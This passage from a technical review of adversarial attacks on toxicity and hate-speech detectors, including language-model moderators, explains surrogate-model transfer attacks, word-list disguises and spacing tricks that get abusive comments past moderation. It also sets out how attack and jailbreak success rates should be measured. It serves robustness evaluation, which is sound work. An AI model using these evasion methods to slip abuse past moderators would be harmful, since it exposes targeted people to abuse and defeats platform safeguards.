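|---|---|---|---|---|---|
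| Yelp | LBA | 200 | none stated | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| Yelp | HQA-Attack | 1,000 | none stated | about 99% | 9.9% |
| Yelp | PivotAttack | 100 | not fully stated | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| MR | LBA | 100 | none stated | 93.6% | 17.0% |
| MR | PivotAttack | 100 | not fully stated | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| MR | LimeAttack | 100 | under 10% | 26.5% | 5.4% |

Even with the budget fixed at 100 queries, LeapAttack's success rate on MR ranges from 26.5% to 93.6%. The low figure comes from Zhu and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. Guo and colleagues state no such limit, and they can't have enforced a strict one, because they report averages of up to 39% of words changed on news stories.

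Liang and colleagues are less clear about their limits. Their appendix gives a "base perturbation rate" of 10% for PivotAttack, but not the maximum it can rise to or the limit for the other attacks. They seem to have used a 10% limit when choosing texts. For a dataset of very short reviews, they kept only sentences of more than 10 words, because some shorter ones were unsuitable for their limit on changes. Eleven words is the shortest length at which changing one word alters less than 10% of the text.

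A 10% limit on changed words would explain most of the gap on Yelp. The reviews in the PivotAttack tests average 133 words, so an attack could change about 13 words per review. A random start may change several dozen, and the attack then has to restore most of them within 100 queries. In the LBA tests, LeapAttack had twice as many queries and still left 23% of the words changed on average. Many of those successes would count as failures under a 10% limit, though the average doesn't show how many.

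Under the strict limit in the PivotAttack tests, LeapAttack flipped only the easiest reviews, which need few changes. The low share of words changed therefore doesn't mean that LeapAttack had become subtler.

TextHacker's results fall in between: with 2,000 queries and a limit of 25%, three decision-only attacks succeeded on 57% to 63% of Yelp reviews against BERT. That is well below 97%, despite ten times as many queries. The comparison is imperfect because Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word, while the other papers mostly allowed 50. The choice of texts and the way of counting could also shift the results a little, but they can't explain a gap of 91 points, since BERT classified about 96% of the original Yelp reviews correctly.

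Neither of the 2026 papers tests the other's attack, so they don't show whether LBA or PivotAttack works better under the same limits. An evaluator can avoid this problem by logging every version that passes, along with the number of queries used and words changed. One run then gives the success rate at several limits. For example, an attack might get 180 of 200 seed texts (90%) past a detector, but only 90 (45%) with at most a quarter of the words changed and 30 (15%) with at most a tenth.

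### What carries over to toxicity detectors

All of these results come from sentiment, topic and sentence-pair classifiers. A random start might do worse against a toxicity detector, because a flag often depends on very few words. Take a comment with 20 replaceable words, two of which are insults that must both change. If the attack picks six words at random, the 30% limit in the genetic algorithm, the chance that it picks both insults is:

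(6/20) × (5/19) ≈ 8%

Without a limit, the attack would have to replace 14 words on average to change both insults. The restoring stage would then undo nearly all the harmless changes and leave the insults altered, as in the "silly fool" example. A low perturbation rate would not be reassuring here, because the few changed words would be the ones that made the comment toxic.

Liu and colleagues address the objection that real attackers don't need polished adversarial examples. They accept that it may be reasonable in security, but argue that quality matters for testing models and creating training data. Someone posting abuse may not care about clumsy grammar or a high perturbation rate, as long as readers still understand the insult.

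Decision-only tests on toxicity detectors are hard to find. Saxena (2020) names toxic content detection as a use for *TextDecepter*, an early decision-only attack, but the later papers above tested other tasks. In 2024, Bespalov and colleagues described the literature on attacking toxicity detectors by any method as very limited, though they overlooked TextBugger's tests on Perspective.

The closest evidence in these papers on language models prompted to act as moderators again comes from sentiment classification. With 50 queries and no stated limit on changes, the random start succeeded on 89.6% of film reviews against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against a GPT-4o model. With 100 queries and the 10% limit, LimeAttack succeeded on 25% against the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues found that training a small Qwen model for the task, instead of only prompting it, cut PivotAttack's success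 rate on Yelp from 16.1% to 3.9%. These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and moderation is a different task, so an evaluator would need to run new tests.

Language models can also give different verdicts on the same text. This is a particular problem for decision-only attacks because they restore original words until the text is close to being flagged again, so the final version is often borderline. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds random noise inside the classifier as a defence, so that an attack may stop at a text that passed only by luck. If a detector flags a text 60% of the time, the text has a 40% chance of passing one query but only about a 1% chance of passing five in a row. Testers should resubmit each final text several times before counting it as a success.

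An attacker can also avoid the ranking problem by finding the important words without querying the detector. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) assumes that users get only weak signals about what a detector flags, but can download public comments with toxicity labels. Its attack trains a simple classifier on these comments, takes the 50,000 words and symbols most strongly associated with toxicity, and disguises them wherever they appear in the test texts. Against the invented detector, an attacker with such a list could probably pick out "stupid" and "idiot" before submitting any text.

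## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the search on a substitute model, which they can query freely and whose gradients may be available, and submits only the finished text to the target.

Some attackers copy the target to make their surrogate. They submit a few thousand texts to the target, record the labels it returns, and train a local model to reproduce them. Security researchers call this model stealing. Other attackers use a surrogate unconnected to the target, such as a detector trained on public comments or a list of toxic words, and don't query the target until they submit the finished text.

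### Why some edits transfer and others don't

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov et al., 2024) attributes transfer to similarity between models. Networks trained on similar data often learn similar features and class boundaries, so an edit that fools one is likely to fool another.

Toxicity detectors also tend to rely on the same words. Shen and colleagues listed the 15 most influential words for each of their three target detectors, and seven words appeared in all three lists. An attack that finds the important words for one detector therefore also finds many of the important words for the others.

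But the target also has to treat the replacement as harmless, and detectors may differ more on that. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate for the invented detector. The surrogate learns the right bias and the right weights for "stupid", "idiot" and "silly". Its training data contained "fool" only in comments that the detector passed, so it gives the word a weight of −0.3 instead of 0.3.

| Text | Surrogate | Invented detector |
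|---|---|---|
| You are a stupid idiot | 0.89, flagged | 0.89, flagged |
| You are a stupid dunce | 0.52, flagged | 0.52, flagged |
| You are a stupid fool | 0.45, passes | 0.60, flagged |
| You are a silly fool | 0.21, passes | 0.33, passes |

A comment can include or leave out each of the four weighted words, which gives 16 combinations. The two models agree on 15 of them, or 94%. They disagree only when a comment contains "stupid" and "fool" but neither of the other two words. A greedy search on the surrogate produces exactly that combination. It tries "fool" and "dunce" in place of "idiot", finds that "stupid fool" passes, and stops, but the real detector flags the text.

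High agreement between the surrogate and the target on ordinary comments doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer. The search looks for texts that the surrogate wrongly passes, whether or not the target makes the same mistake. Even a few differences between the models can make many attacks fail on the target if the search keeps finding those differences.

The attacker has a better chance of evading the real detector if they keep editing until the score is well below the surrogate's threshold. "Silly fool" scores 0.21 on the surrogate, low enough that the text also passes the real detector. This takes an extra edit and makes the insult milder.

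### A surrogate trained on the detector's verdicts

HateBench has the closest like-for-like comparison between direct and transfer attacks, because Shen and colleagues ran TextFooler on the same hateful texts both ways. For the transfer attacks, they trained RoBERTa and BERT surrogates for each target on about 5,800 texts that the target had labelled. They then ran TextFooler on each surrogate and submitted each finished text to the target once.

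TextFooler succeeded on 96.6% of the texts when run directly on Perspective. When run on the RoBERTa surrogate, it succeeded on 99.2%, but only 47.1% got past Perspective. Using the surrogate's gradients raised that to 48.7%, or two more texts out of about 120.

The surrogate agreed with Perspective on 95.5% of the ordinary texts that Shen and colleagues had held back for testing, but only about half of the adversarial examples transferred. The two models therefore agreed much less often on adversarial examples than on ordinary texts.

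Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment. The table gives the share of texts that got past each target after a gradient-free attack on a substitute model.

| Target | Seed texts | RoBERTa surrogate | BERT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | original study | 47.1% | 37.8% |
| | same texts, repeated | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| | new sample | 43.3% | 34.2% |
| | regenerated | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| text-moderation | original study | 32.7% | 25.4% |
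| omni-moderation | same texts | 27.4% | 22.1% |
| | new sample | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| | regenerated | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| TweetHate | original study | 49.6% | 20.8% |
| | same texts, repeated | 59.7% | 20.2% |
| | new sample | 52.1% | 21.0% |
| | regenerated | 43.7% | 18.5% |

Direct TextFooler succeeded on 88% to 99% of the texts in all of these settings, so losing direct access lowered the attacker's success rate by roughly 40 to 80 percentage points.

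On TweetHate, the RoBERTa surrogate did more than twice as well as the BERT one every time. TweetHate is itself based on RoBERTa, so the surrogate shared its architecture, its tokenizer and probably much of what it learned in pretraining. The surrogates differed much less in how often they agreed with TweetHate, at 95.5% for RoBERTa and 93.3% for BERT in the original study. On Perspective, which has a different architecture, RoBERTa did better only some of the time. An attacker who can guess what kind of model a platform uses may gain more from that than from a slightly more accurate copy.

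Becker and colleagues compared attacks with and without surrogate gradients across three sets of texts, three targets and two surrogates. Gradients raised the transfer rate in nine comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in four. The paper concludes that gradients slightly improve the attack, but these results are more mixed than that. I would expect this if gradients mainly help the search find the surrogate's mistakes, because the search already found nearly all of those without gradients.

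The seed texts came from the same dataset as the surrogate's training texts, so the surrogate had probably trained on about four fifths of them. This favoured the attacker, and an attacker with their own texts to disguise might do worse than these figures. The attacker also had a disadvantage, which Shen and colleagues stress, because the dataset was unlike the targets' training data. Shen and colleagues don't report how many of the transferred texts were still hateful. The surrogate attack on Perspective changed 18.9% of the words, compared with 11.9% for the direct attack, so the risk of losing the original meaning was probably higher.

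### What a surrogate costs

Shen and colleagues count one query to Perspective per text, which leaves out the queries used to label the training data. With those included, the totals for 120 seed texts are:

direct: 329 × 120 = 39,480 queries for about 116 successes, or 341 per success

surrogate: 5,826 + 120 = 5,946 queries for about 57 successes, or 105 per success

The surrogate attack uses fewer queries per success here because the attacker spreads the training queries over many texts. Below about 37 texts, the direct attack would use fewer queries per success, so someone with a single text to post has no reason to train a surrogate this way.

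Attacks prepared on a RoBERTa surrogate trained on only 100 labelled texts still got 23.3% of the attacked texts past TweetHate. Labelling the training texts took 100 queries, fewer than half the number direct TextFooler used per text on average.

Training a surrogate also suits an attacker with decision-only access, who sees labels but not scores. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on the labels that the targets returned. The surrogate then supplies the scores that TextFooler needs to rank words.

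The training queries are separate texts, not hundreds of versions of one comment as in a search, so a check for near-duplicates could miss them. Shen and colleagues recommend watching for this phase, when an attacker is most likely to send many similar requests. Half of the texts in their experiment were hate speech, so an account that sent them all to a platform would stand out for that alone.

An attacker or tester may not need to query Perspective to train a surrogate, because they could use the archive of scores that Hartmann and colleagues released. Once Perspective closes, though, nobody will be able to check whether results from the surrogate transfer to it.

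### Surrogates with no connection to the target

Gil and colleagues attacked Perspective without training on its outputs. They trained a network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip's successful attacks on their own toxicity detector. DistFlip predicts which character in a comment to change and what to change it to, and it needs no gradients once trained.

The best version of DistFlip, which imitates HotFlip, ran about 39 times as fast as HotFlip with a beam of 10 and needed only slightly more character swaps per comment to fool the local detector (5.05 compared with 4.5).

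Gil and colleagues used DistFlip to edit 136 toxic comments until the local detector's score fell below 0.5, and then submitted them to Perspective. The average Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments no longer scored above 0.7, the threshold Gil and colleagues used for toxicity. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have caught more of them. Because the editing stopped as soon as the local score fell below 0.5, it left little margin for differences between the models. In a separate check, people judged 87.6% of attacked sentences toxic, almost the same as the 89.8% for unedited ones.

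The 42% can't be compared directly with HateBench's 47.1%. HateBench used word substitutions and a much stricter threshold of 0.356, while Gil and colleagues changed characters and chose toxic comments similar to their local detector's training data.

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) show in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* how much the choice of surrogate matters. They used each of four detectors in turn as the surrogate and tested the resulting attacks on the other three. Three of the detectors, NULI, vradivchev and MIDAS, came from a 2019 contest on offensive tweets. NULI and vradivchev are based on BERT, while MIDAS combines three older kinds of network. The fourth detector was Perspective.

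Their attack finds the important words by deleting words and checking how the prediction changes, then tries 20 nearby words from an embedding as replacements. To find replacements that real posters use, they collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers flagged. They used the remaining 8.5 million to adjust an ordinary Twitter embedding, expecting them to include offensive tweets that people had reported but classifiers had missed.

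The table shows the drop in the number of offensive tweets caught, as a share of those the target caught before the attack. The figures are calculated from the accuracies Rusert and colleagues report for the adjusted embedding.

| Surrogate | NULI | vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | – | 67% | 45% | 46% |
| vradivchev | 64% | – | 45% | 38% |
| MIDAS | 30% | 42% | – | 34% |
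| Perspective | 36% | 54% | 42% | – |

The two BERT detectors were the best surrogates for each other, which fits the TweetHate results. Perspective also worked as a surrogate for unrelated detectors. An attacker who can't query a platform's private detector could therefore run the search against a public moderation service and expect some of the resulting texts to fool the private detector too.

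Adjusting the embedding with evasive tweets gave a clear advantage only against NULI, and mainly when vradivchev was the surrogate. The ordinary embedding did slightly better against Perspective and MIDAS, even though the adjusted one ranked evasive replacements higher. On average, the nearest replacement that evaded detection was third on the list for an offensive word in the adjusted embedding, compared with eleventh in the ordinary one.

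The collection wasn't fully independent of the target detectors either. Rusert and colleagues filtered the deleted tweets with every detector they later attacked except Perspective. A real attacker would not have a private detector's classifications of 13 million tweets.

A much cruder method worked better against Perspective than any of these attacks. Rusert and colleagues used a trick from earlier research that needs no surrogate. When they removed the spaces between words and added the word "love", Perspective caught 56% fewer offensive tweets. They point out that software that splits run-together words can undo much of this, whereas word substitutions have no such simple fix. Evaluators should still include fixed tricks, because a detector's input may not go through that software first.

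### Using only a word list

The word-list attack in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* needs even less than a surrogate detector, because it never searches for the best edit. It disguises each listed word by scrambling the middle letters, substituting look-alike characters, or swapping in a similarly spelled word, choosing among the three at random. It also copies harmless phrases from the comment to its end, to dilute the toxic part.

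The table shows the share of toxic texts that four kinds of detector caught before and after the attack.

| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Fall | Tweets | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2% to 34.4% | 58% | 62.1% to 24.6% | 60% |
| fastText embeddings | 90.2% to 48.5% | 46% | 63.3% to 35.0% | 45% |
| ELMo embeddings | 88.7% to 56.9% | 36% | 59.6% to 35.0% | 41% |
| BERT | 91.4% to 59.7% | 35% | 72.1% to 34.2% | 53% |

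fastText and ELMo are older ways of representing words that can cope with unfamiliar spellings. The list came from neither test set, but it worked on both tweets and Wikipedia comments. For BERT, it worked better on tweets, perhaps because a short tweet has less context for identifying the disguised word.

These drops are in the same range as the transfer rates from surrogates, although the attack doesn't use any detector's output. The comparison is rough, because the attack edits every listed word and has no limit on the size of its changes. Ten readers rated original and altered comments, and the difference in perceived toxicity wasn't statistically significant. For a poster who gets one try, a good list of insults may be about as useful as a surrogate.

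### Reusing a stored set of adversarial examples

A tester can also prepare adversarial examples once and try them on many detectors. For TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues ran 25 versions of attacks such as ToxicTrap, TextFooler and DeepWordBug on three local detectors. After filtering out poor examples, they tested four moderation systems on about 38,500 examples based on Jigsaw comments and 16,000 based on tweets. One of the systems was NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, which they ran with GPT-3.5.

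Each cell gives the rate for Jigsaw comments, then for tweets. The last column shows how often each system flagged harmless texts that Zhu and colleagues had edited to make the local detectors flag them.

| System | Unedited toxic texts missed | Adversarial examples missed | Edited harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1%, 17.8% | 36.2%, 36.1% | 81.3%, 2.4% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 24.1%, 24.9% | 21.7%, 36.4% | 33.4%, 2.4% |
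| Llama Guard, first version | 43.8%, 26.8% | 77.2%, 67.4% | 3.5%, 3.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.9%, 7.3% | 60.3%, 49.6% |

Zhu and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples that the target model misses. But they didn't require the target to have flagged the original text, so the rate includes texts it would have missed without the edits. OpenAI's model missed 24.1% of the unedited Jigsaw comments and 21.7% of the adversarial examples, so the 21.7% isn't evidence that the edits fooled it. The filtering may have removed borderline comments that the model tended to miss. On tweets, however, its miss rate rose by about 12 percentage points.

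NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest adversarial examples but flagged about half or more of the edited harmless texts. Part of its apparent robustness may therefore come from flagging many texts whether or not they are toxic. Llama Guard showed the opposite pattern. There were only 126 harmless tweets, so the rates for them are imprecise.

### Transfer to language-model moderators

A low transfer rate can be misleading if it combines evasions with false alarms. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested Llama Guard 2 on adversarial examples that had fooled their BERT and RoBERTa detectors. On ToxiGen, only 8% to 15% transferred overall, which they call negligible, while their direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80.5% of the time. Among toxic texts, however, 31% to 42% transferred, close to the rates for Perspective.

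On Jigsaw comments, the transfer rate was only 1.8% to 3.1%, but this is little evidence of robustness. Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before any edits, because its list of banned content doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. A transfer counts only if the model classified the original comment correctly, so very few comments could count.

These results don't show how well such attacks transfer to newer language-model moderators. An evaluator can find out by submitting the unedited texts, keeping those the detector flags, and then trying versions of them prepared on several surrogates, including one with a similar architecture if possible. If few transfer, the next step is to attack the detector directly with the same texts, because a direct attack on Perspective and Llama Guard 2 succeeded far more often than the transfer results suggested.

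## How an attack success rate is calculated

Studies count successes and attacked texts differently when calculating an attack success rate (ASR), which can change the rate by several percentage points.

### Which texts go in the denominator

HateBench's mismatched thresholds for OpenAI's text-moderation show why the denominator of a success rate matters. A text could be chosen as a seed if it scored at least 0.055, but an attack counted as a success once the score fell below 0.37. Becker and colleagues found that six of the 120 texts were already below 0.37 before the attack had changed a word.

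The published rates for text-moderation mostly fit a denominator of 114, which suggests that the attack software skipped the six. DeepWordBug's 72.8%, for example, is 83 out of 114. Other treatments would have given different rates:

| Treatment of the six texts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 83/114 | 72.8% |
| Count them as successes | 89/120 | 74.2% |
| Count them as failures | 83/120 | 69.2% |

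It is best to leave out any text that the detector didn't flag before the attack. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) do this in the experiments in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, so that a classifier's ordinary errors don't distort its attack success rate (ASR). But an earlier passage of their paper defines the rate over all test examples. With that denominator, a detector could have a lower ASR because it catches less abuse. If it flagged only 100 of 250 toxic comments and the attack got all 100 through, the ASR would be 40% instead of 100%.

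Readers can sometimes work out an unstated denominator from a reported percentage. DeepWordBug's 78.2% success rate on Perspective matches 93 out of 119 texts, but no whole number out of 120. The other Perspective rates also fit 119, so one of the 120 seed texts seems to have been left out of the calculation.

### Attacks that run out of budget

If an attack reaches its limit on queries or changed words, it has failed within that limit, and the text should stay in the denominator. Suppose an attack on 200 seed texts succeeds on 150, runs out of substitutes on 20 and runs out of queries on 30. The attack success rate is 150/200, or 75%. Dropping the 30 unfinished searches would raise it to 150/170, or 88%, by removing texts that were probably harder than average.

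Reporting the 30 unfinished searches separately is still useful, because it shows that the same attack would have succeeded on between 75% and 90% of the texts with unlimited queries. By contrast, a search that crashed or lost its connection to the detector gives no information about the text, so the tester should rerun it.

Failed attacks also affect the average number of queries if they are counted. If 150 successful attacks took 100 queries each and 50 failed attacks took 500 each, the average is 100 for the successful attacks and 200 for all attacks. An operator deciding whether a rate limit would stop an attacker needs to know which average a paper reports.

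### Accuracy under attack

Many papers report a classifier's accuracy under attack instead of an ASR. If the attack tries every text that the classifier got right, and the texts it got wrong still count as errors, each figure gives the other:

accuracy under attack = accuracy before × (1 − ASR)

ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy before)

Morris and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified film-review sentences. DeepWordBug cut its accuracy from 77.30% to 23.46%, an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.7%. TextFooler cut it to 2.23%, an ASR of 97.1%.

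The two measures can rank two classifiers differently on robustness. Morris and colleagues also trained a version of the LSTM on TextFooler's adversarial examples, then attacked both versions with HotFlip. The last column is calculated from the two versions' accuracies.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under HotFlip | HotFlip's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.30% | 64.57% | 16.5% |
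| Trained on TextFooler's examples | 61.85% | 55.75% | 9.9% |

The extra training lowered both the ASR and the accuracy under attack. The trained model resisted HotFlip better on the sentences it classified correctly, but it misclassified many more unedited sentences. Reporting only one of the two measures would hide either the improved resistance or the increase in errors.

For a toxicity detector, the useful version of the formula replaces accuracy with recall, the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. Overall accuracy can stay high even when every attack succeeds. If 10% of a test set is toxic and the detector starts out perfect, an ASR of 100% lowers its accuracy only to 90%.

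### Sampling error

With 120 seed texts, an ASR depends noticeably on which texts the tester happened to draw. The usual approximation for DeepWordBug's 78.2% on Perspective is:

standard error = √(0.782 × 0.218 / 120) = 0.038

95% interval = 0.782 ± 1.96 × 0.038 = 0.71 to 0.86

The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. Halving it requires four times as many texts, and reducing it to three points requires about 730 in total.

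This approximation is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. For TextFooler's 97.5% success rate on TweetHate, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that most statistics packages include, gives 93% to 99%.

Two attacks are easier to compare if both use the same seed texts. Suppose one attack succeeds on 150 of 200 texts and another on 160. If the results are treated as separate samples, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. But if both attacks succeeded on the same 145 texts, the first succeeded alone on 5 texts and the second alone on 15. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Testers can do this calculation only if they keep the result for each text.

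### What fresh seed texts did to HateBench

When Becker and colleagues reran the attacks on the original 120 texts, the success rates of DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler on Perspective and TweetHate changed by at most 1.7 points. The success rate of Paraphrase, which relies on a language model's random output, changed by up to five points.

They selected a new sample of 120 texts using the same thresholds as for the attacks. Across 12 comparisons, the attack success rate fell by an average of about six percentage points (0.062). The ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). They write that the 12 comparisons cover OpenAI's detector and TweetHate, but the average drop calculated from their published rates is 0.062 only for Perspective and TweetHate.

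Becker and colleagues think the mismatched threshold probably made the original texts too easy, but I doubt that it explains much. The mismatch concerned OpenAI's detector, where the ASR fell least, by 1.9 points on average, compared with 4.6 for TweetHate and 7.8 for Perspective. Six texts are also too few to change the rate much. If all six were successes for DeepWordBug on Perspective, removing them would lower its reproduced ASR from 77.3% to 76.1%, while the new sample gave 71.7%.

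Hate speech from jailbroken models made up 83% of the original sample, but 95% of the texts it should have come from. A random draw of 120 would almost never be that far off, so something else influenced the selection. The reproduction doesn't test whether those texts are harder to disguise.

Chance probably accounts for some of the fall. DeepWordBug's 71.7% is inside the interval calculated above. Becker and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012 for the overall fall, but their test treats the 12 comparisons as independent. All the attacks used the same seed texts, so an unusually hard sample would lower every rate. TextFooler's drop on Perspective, from 96.6% to 88.3%, is about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

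I trust HateBench's large differences between attacks more than its exact percentages, because several of those percentages changed by eight to ten points on a new sample from the same dataset.

### The share of all hateful texts that pass

An ASR leaves out the hateful texts that the detector misses without any attack. To include them, add the two groups:

share that passes = (1 − recall) + recall × ASR

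Shen and colleagues measured a recall of 0.867 for Perspective on their full dataset. With DeepWordBug's ASR of 0.782, the calculation is:

0.133 + 0.867 × 0.782 = 0.811

Out of 1,000 hateful texts, 133 would pass unedited and the attack would get another 678 through, leaving 189 flagged.

The calculation is valid only if the recall and the ASR come from the same version of the detector at the same threshold. The seed texts must also be typical of the hateful texts that the detector flags. Shen and colleagues used only texts that three detectors had flagged, which probably excluded many borderline texts that were easy to disguise. The true share for Perspective could therefore be higher than 81%.

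Text-moderation's published recall of 0.896 seems to have been measured at a much lower threshold than the 0.37 used for the attacks. Its recall at 0.37 would be lower, so combining the published recall with the attack success rate would understate the share of toxic texts that pass the classifier.

The formula also assumes that everyone whose text is flagged runs the attack. If only one in a hundred did, the share passing Perspective would be:

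0.133 + 0.867 × 0.01 × 0.782 = 0.140

In that case, nearly all the hateful texts that got through would be ones the detector missed without any attack. An operator in that position might gain more from improving ordinary recall than from defending against search programs. (All these figures also include edited texts that are no longer hateful, which a tester should discount.)

### Moving the threshold

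A detector's threshold affects both its ASR and its false flags, as in this invented test with 200 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments.

| Threshold | Toxic comments flagged | Attack succeeds on | ASR | All toxic comments that pass | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 95 | 50% | 52.5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 119 | 70% | 74.5% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 119 | 85% | 89.5% | 2% |

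Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by 20 percentage points, but the detector then flags 150 harmless comments instead of 60. A low ASR means little without the rate of false flags, because a detector that flagged every comment would have an ASR of zero.

False flags were already common in HateBench. Perspective's recall of 0.867 means it flagged about 3,157 of the 3,641 hateful texts. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that were hateful, was 0.774, so it flagged about 4,079 texts in all. The other 922 were false flags, or 22% of the 4,197 texts that weren't hateful.

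The ASR doesn't always rise with the threshold, because the threshold also determines which texts are seeds. For example, an attack might be able to lower one toxic comment's score from 0.55 to 0.2, and another's from 0.95 to no less than 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both comments and the attack succeeds on the first, so the ASR is 50%. At 0.7, the detector flags only the second and the attack fails, so the ASR is zero, even though the first comment still gets through.

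The share of all toxic comments that pass is safer for comparing thresholds. It can't fall as the threshold rises, since any version that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.7. Testers who want results at several thresholds should run the attack at the lowest one, because a search run at the highest would stop too early to give results for the lower ones. They should also log every score, so they can check whether each text had a version that would have passed at a higher threshold.

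The choice of threshold matters more for some detectors than for others. Becker and colleagues plotted each detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at every threshold. TweetHate's F1 barely changed over a wide range of thresholds. Perspective and omni-moderation gave more texts middling scores, so their F1 fell faster on either side of the best threshold.

The choice of threshold complicates comparisons between detectors. Becker and colleagues used a threshold of 0.37 for both omni-moderation and text-moderation, and conclude that omni-moderation is slightly more robust because most attacks succeeded less often against it. If omni-moderation tends to give the same text a higher score, then 0.37 is a stricter threshold for it, and some of the improvement would come with extra false flags. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold so that both flag the same share of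 harmless texts.

### Fixed sets of adversarial examples

When a tester submits stored adversarial examples to a new detector, as Zhu and colleagues did with TaeBench, the "success rate" is the share of those examples that the detector misses. It should be reported with the detector's miss rate on the unedited texts, because the detector may have missed the originals too.

Suppose a detector misses 40 of 200 toxic texts before editing and 70 afterwards. At least 30 of the 160 texts it originally flagged must now pass, which gives a success rate of at least 19%. The rate could be as high as 70/160, or 44%, if the detector now catches all 40 texts it missed before. To calculate an ordinary ASR, the tester needs to record both verdicts for each text and use only the texts that the detector flagged before editing.

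With stored examples, some seed texts can also count more than others. One seed text could produce many different TaeBench examples if several of the 25 attacks succeeded on it, so texts that were easy to disguise have more influence on the miss rate. The mix of attacks also affects the miss rate, because twenty of the 25 were variants of ToxicTrap, and they produced two thirds of the examples before filtering. Averaging within each seed text first, and then across seed texts, would remove the imbalance between seed texts but not the one between attacks.

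### Success per text and success per attempt

The ASR counts a text as a success if any version of it gets past the detector, however many versions were flagged first. On Perspective, TextFooler reached an ASR of 96.6% with an average of 329 queries per text, so only about one query in 340 got through.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same distinction for jailbreaks, and show how strongly repeated tries raise a success rate. If each try has an independent probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

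1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has an independent probability p = 5% of succeeding on any text, at least one of 50 tries will succeed on about 92% of texts. The average of p across texts isn't enough to predict this rate. If tries always succeed on 5% of texts and never on the rest, the average is still 5%, but 50 tries succeed on only 5% of texts.

One published comparison that has been criticised gave one jailbreak method a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each harmful request and the second had one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

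Their own experiment shows why a baseline needs the same number of tries as the attack. They sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study that used one answer per request had reported 31% for the same model and requests.

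A toxicity detector with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resubmitting the original gains nothing. The search should instead be compared with random editing under the same query budget and limits on changes. If the target is a language-model moderator whose verdicts vary, the tester should also resubmit the unedited text as many times as the query budget allows. If repetition alone gets half the texts through, an attack with a success rate of 60% has added little.

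Combining several attacks raises the ASR for the same reason that repeated tries do, so the combined rate applies only to the whole set of attacks and their total query budget. Running all five of HateBench's main attacks on every text would take about 1,170 queries per text on Perspective. It would be unfair to compare the combined rate with another detector's rate under DeepWordBug alone, which averaged 126 queries per text.

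Reporting only the highest ASR from several separate attacks causes a smaller problem. Suppose five attacks would each succeed on 80% of texts in the long run, and a tester tries each on its own random sample of 120. The highest of the five ASRs will average about 84% by chance. Using the same seed texts for all five attacks reduces this inflation, since an easy sample raises every result. The tester can remove the inflation by choosing the best attack on one set of texts and measuring its ASR on another.

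### What a report needs to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They add that readers usually can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless the researchers logged their results in detail. For an attack on a toxicity detector, a reader needs at least:

- the detector's name and version, the test date, the threshold, and which labels count as passing
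- where the seed texts came from, how the tester chose them, and whether the detector flagged each one at the threshold used for the attack
- the number of texts attacked and the number of successes, with a 95% interval
- the query budget, the limits on edits, and how the tester counted attacks that ran out of budget or crashed
- how many attacks and random restarts each text faced, and whether one success was enough
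- the detector's recall and its rate of false flags at the same threshold
- for stored examples, the miss rate on the unedited texts
- how many of the successes human readers still judged toxic

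## Checking that the altered text is still toxic

An attack on a toxicity detector can succeed by making the text harmless. In one TaeBench example, the attack changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" in a comment about the people running Seattle. The detector stopped flagging the comment, and the attack software recorded a success. Zhu and colleagues give this as a bad adversarial example because the detector was right to let the new version through. In one of their good examples, "imbecile" became "knucklehead".

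To leave out cases like the first, a tester needs a second number alongside the attack success rate (ASR):

valid success rate = ASR × share of successes that are still toxic in the same way

The attack software calculates the ASR. The second factor needs human readers, or an automatic check that someone has compared with human readers.

### Why attacks tend to remove the insult

An attack can replace several words in a news story about football without changing the topic, because many other words also show it. A comment, however, may be toxic because of only one or two words. If the detector works well, a greedy search changes those words first, and the substitute that lowers the score most is often the mildest, as when "stupid idiot" became "silly fool".

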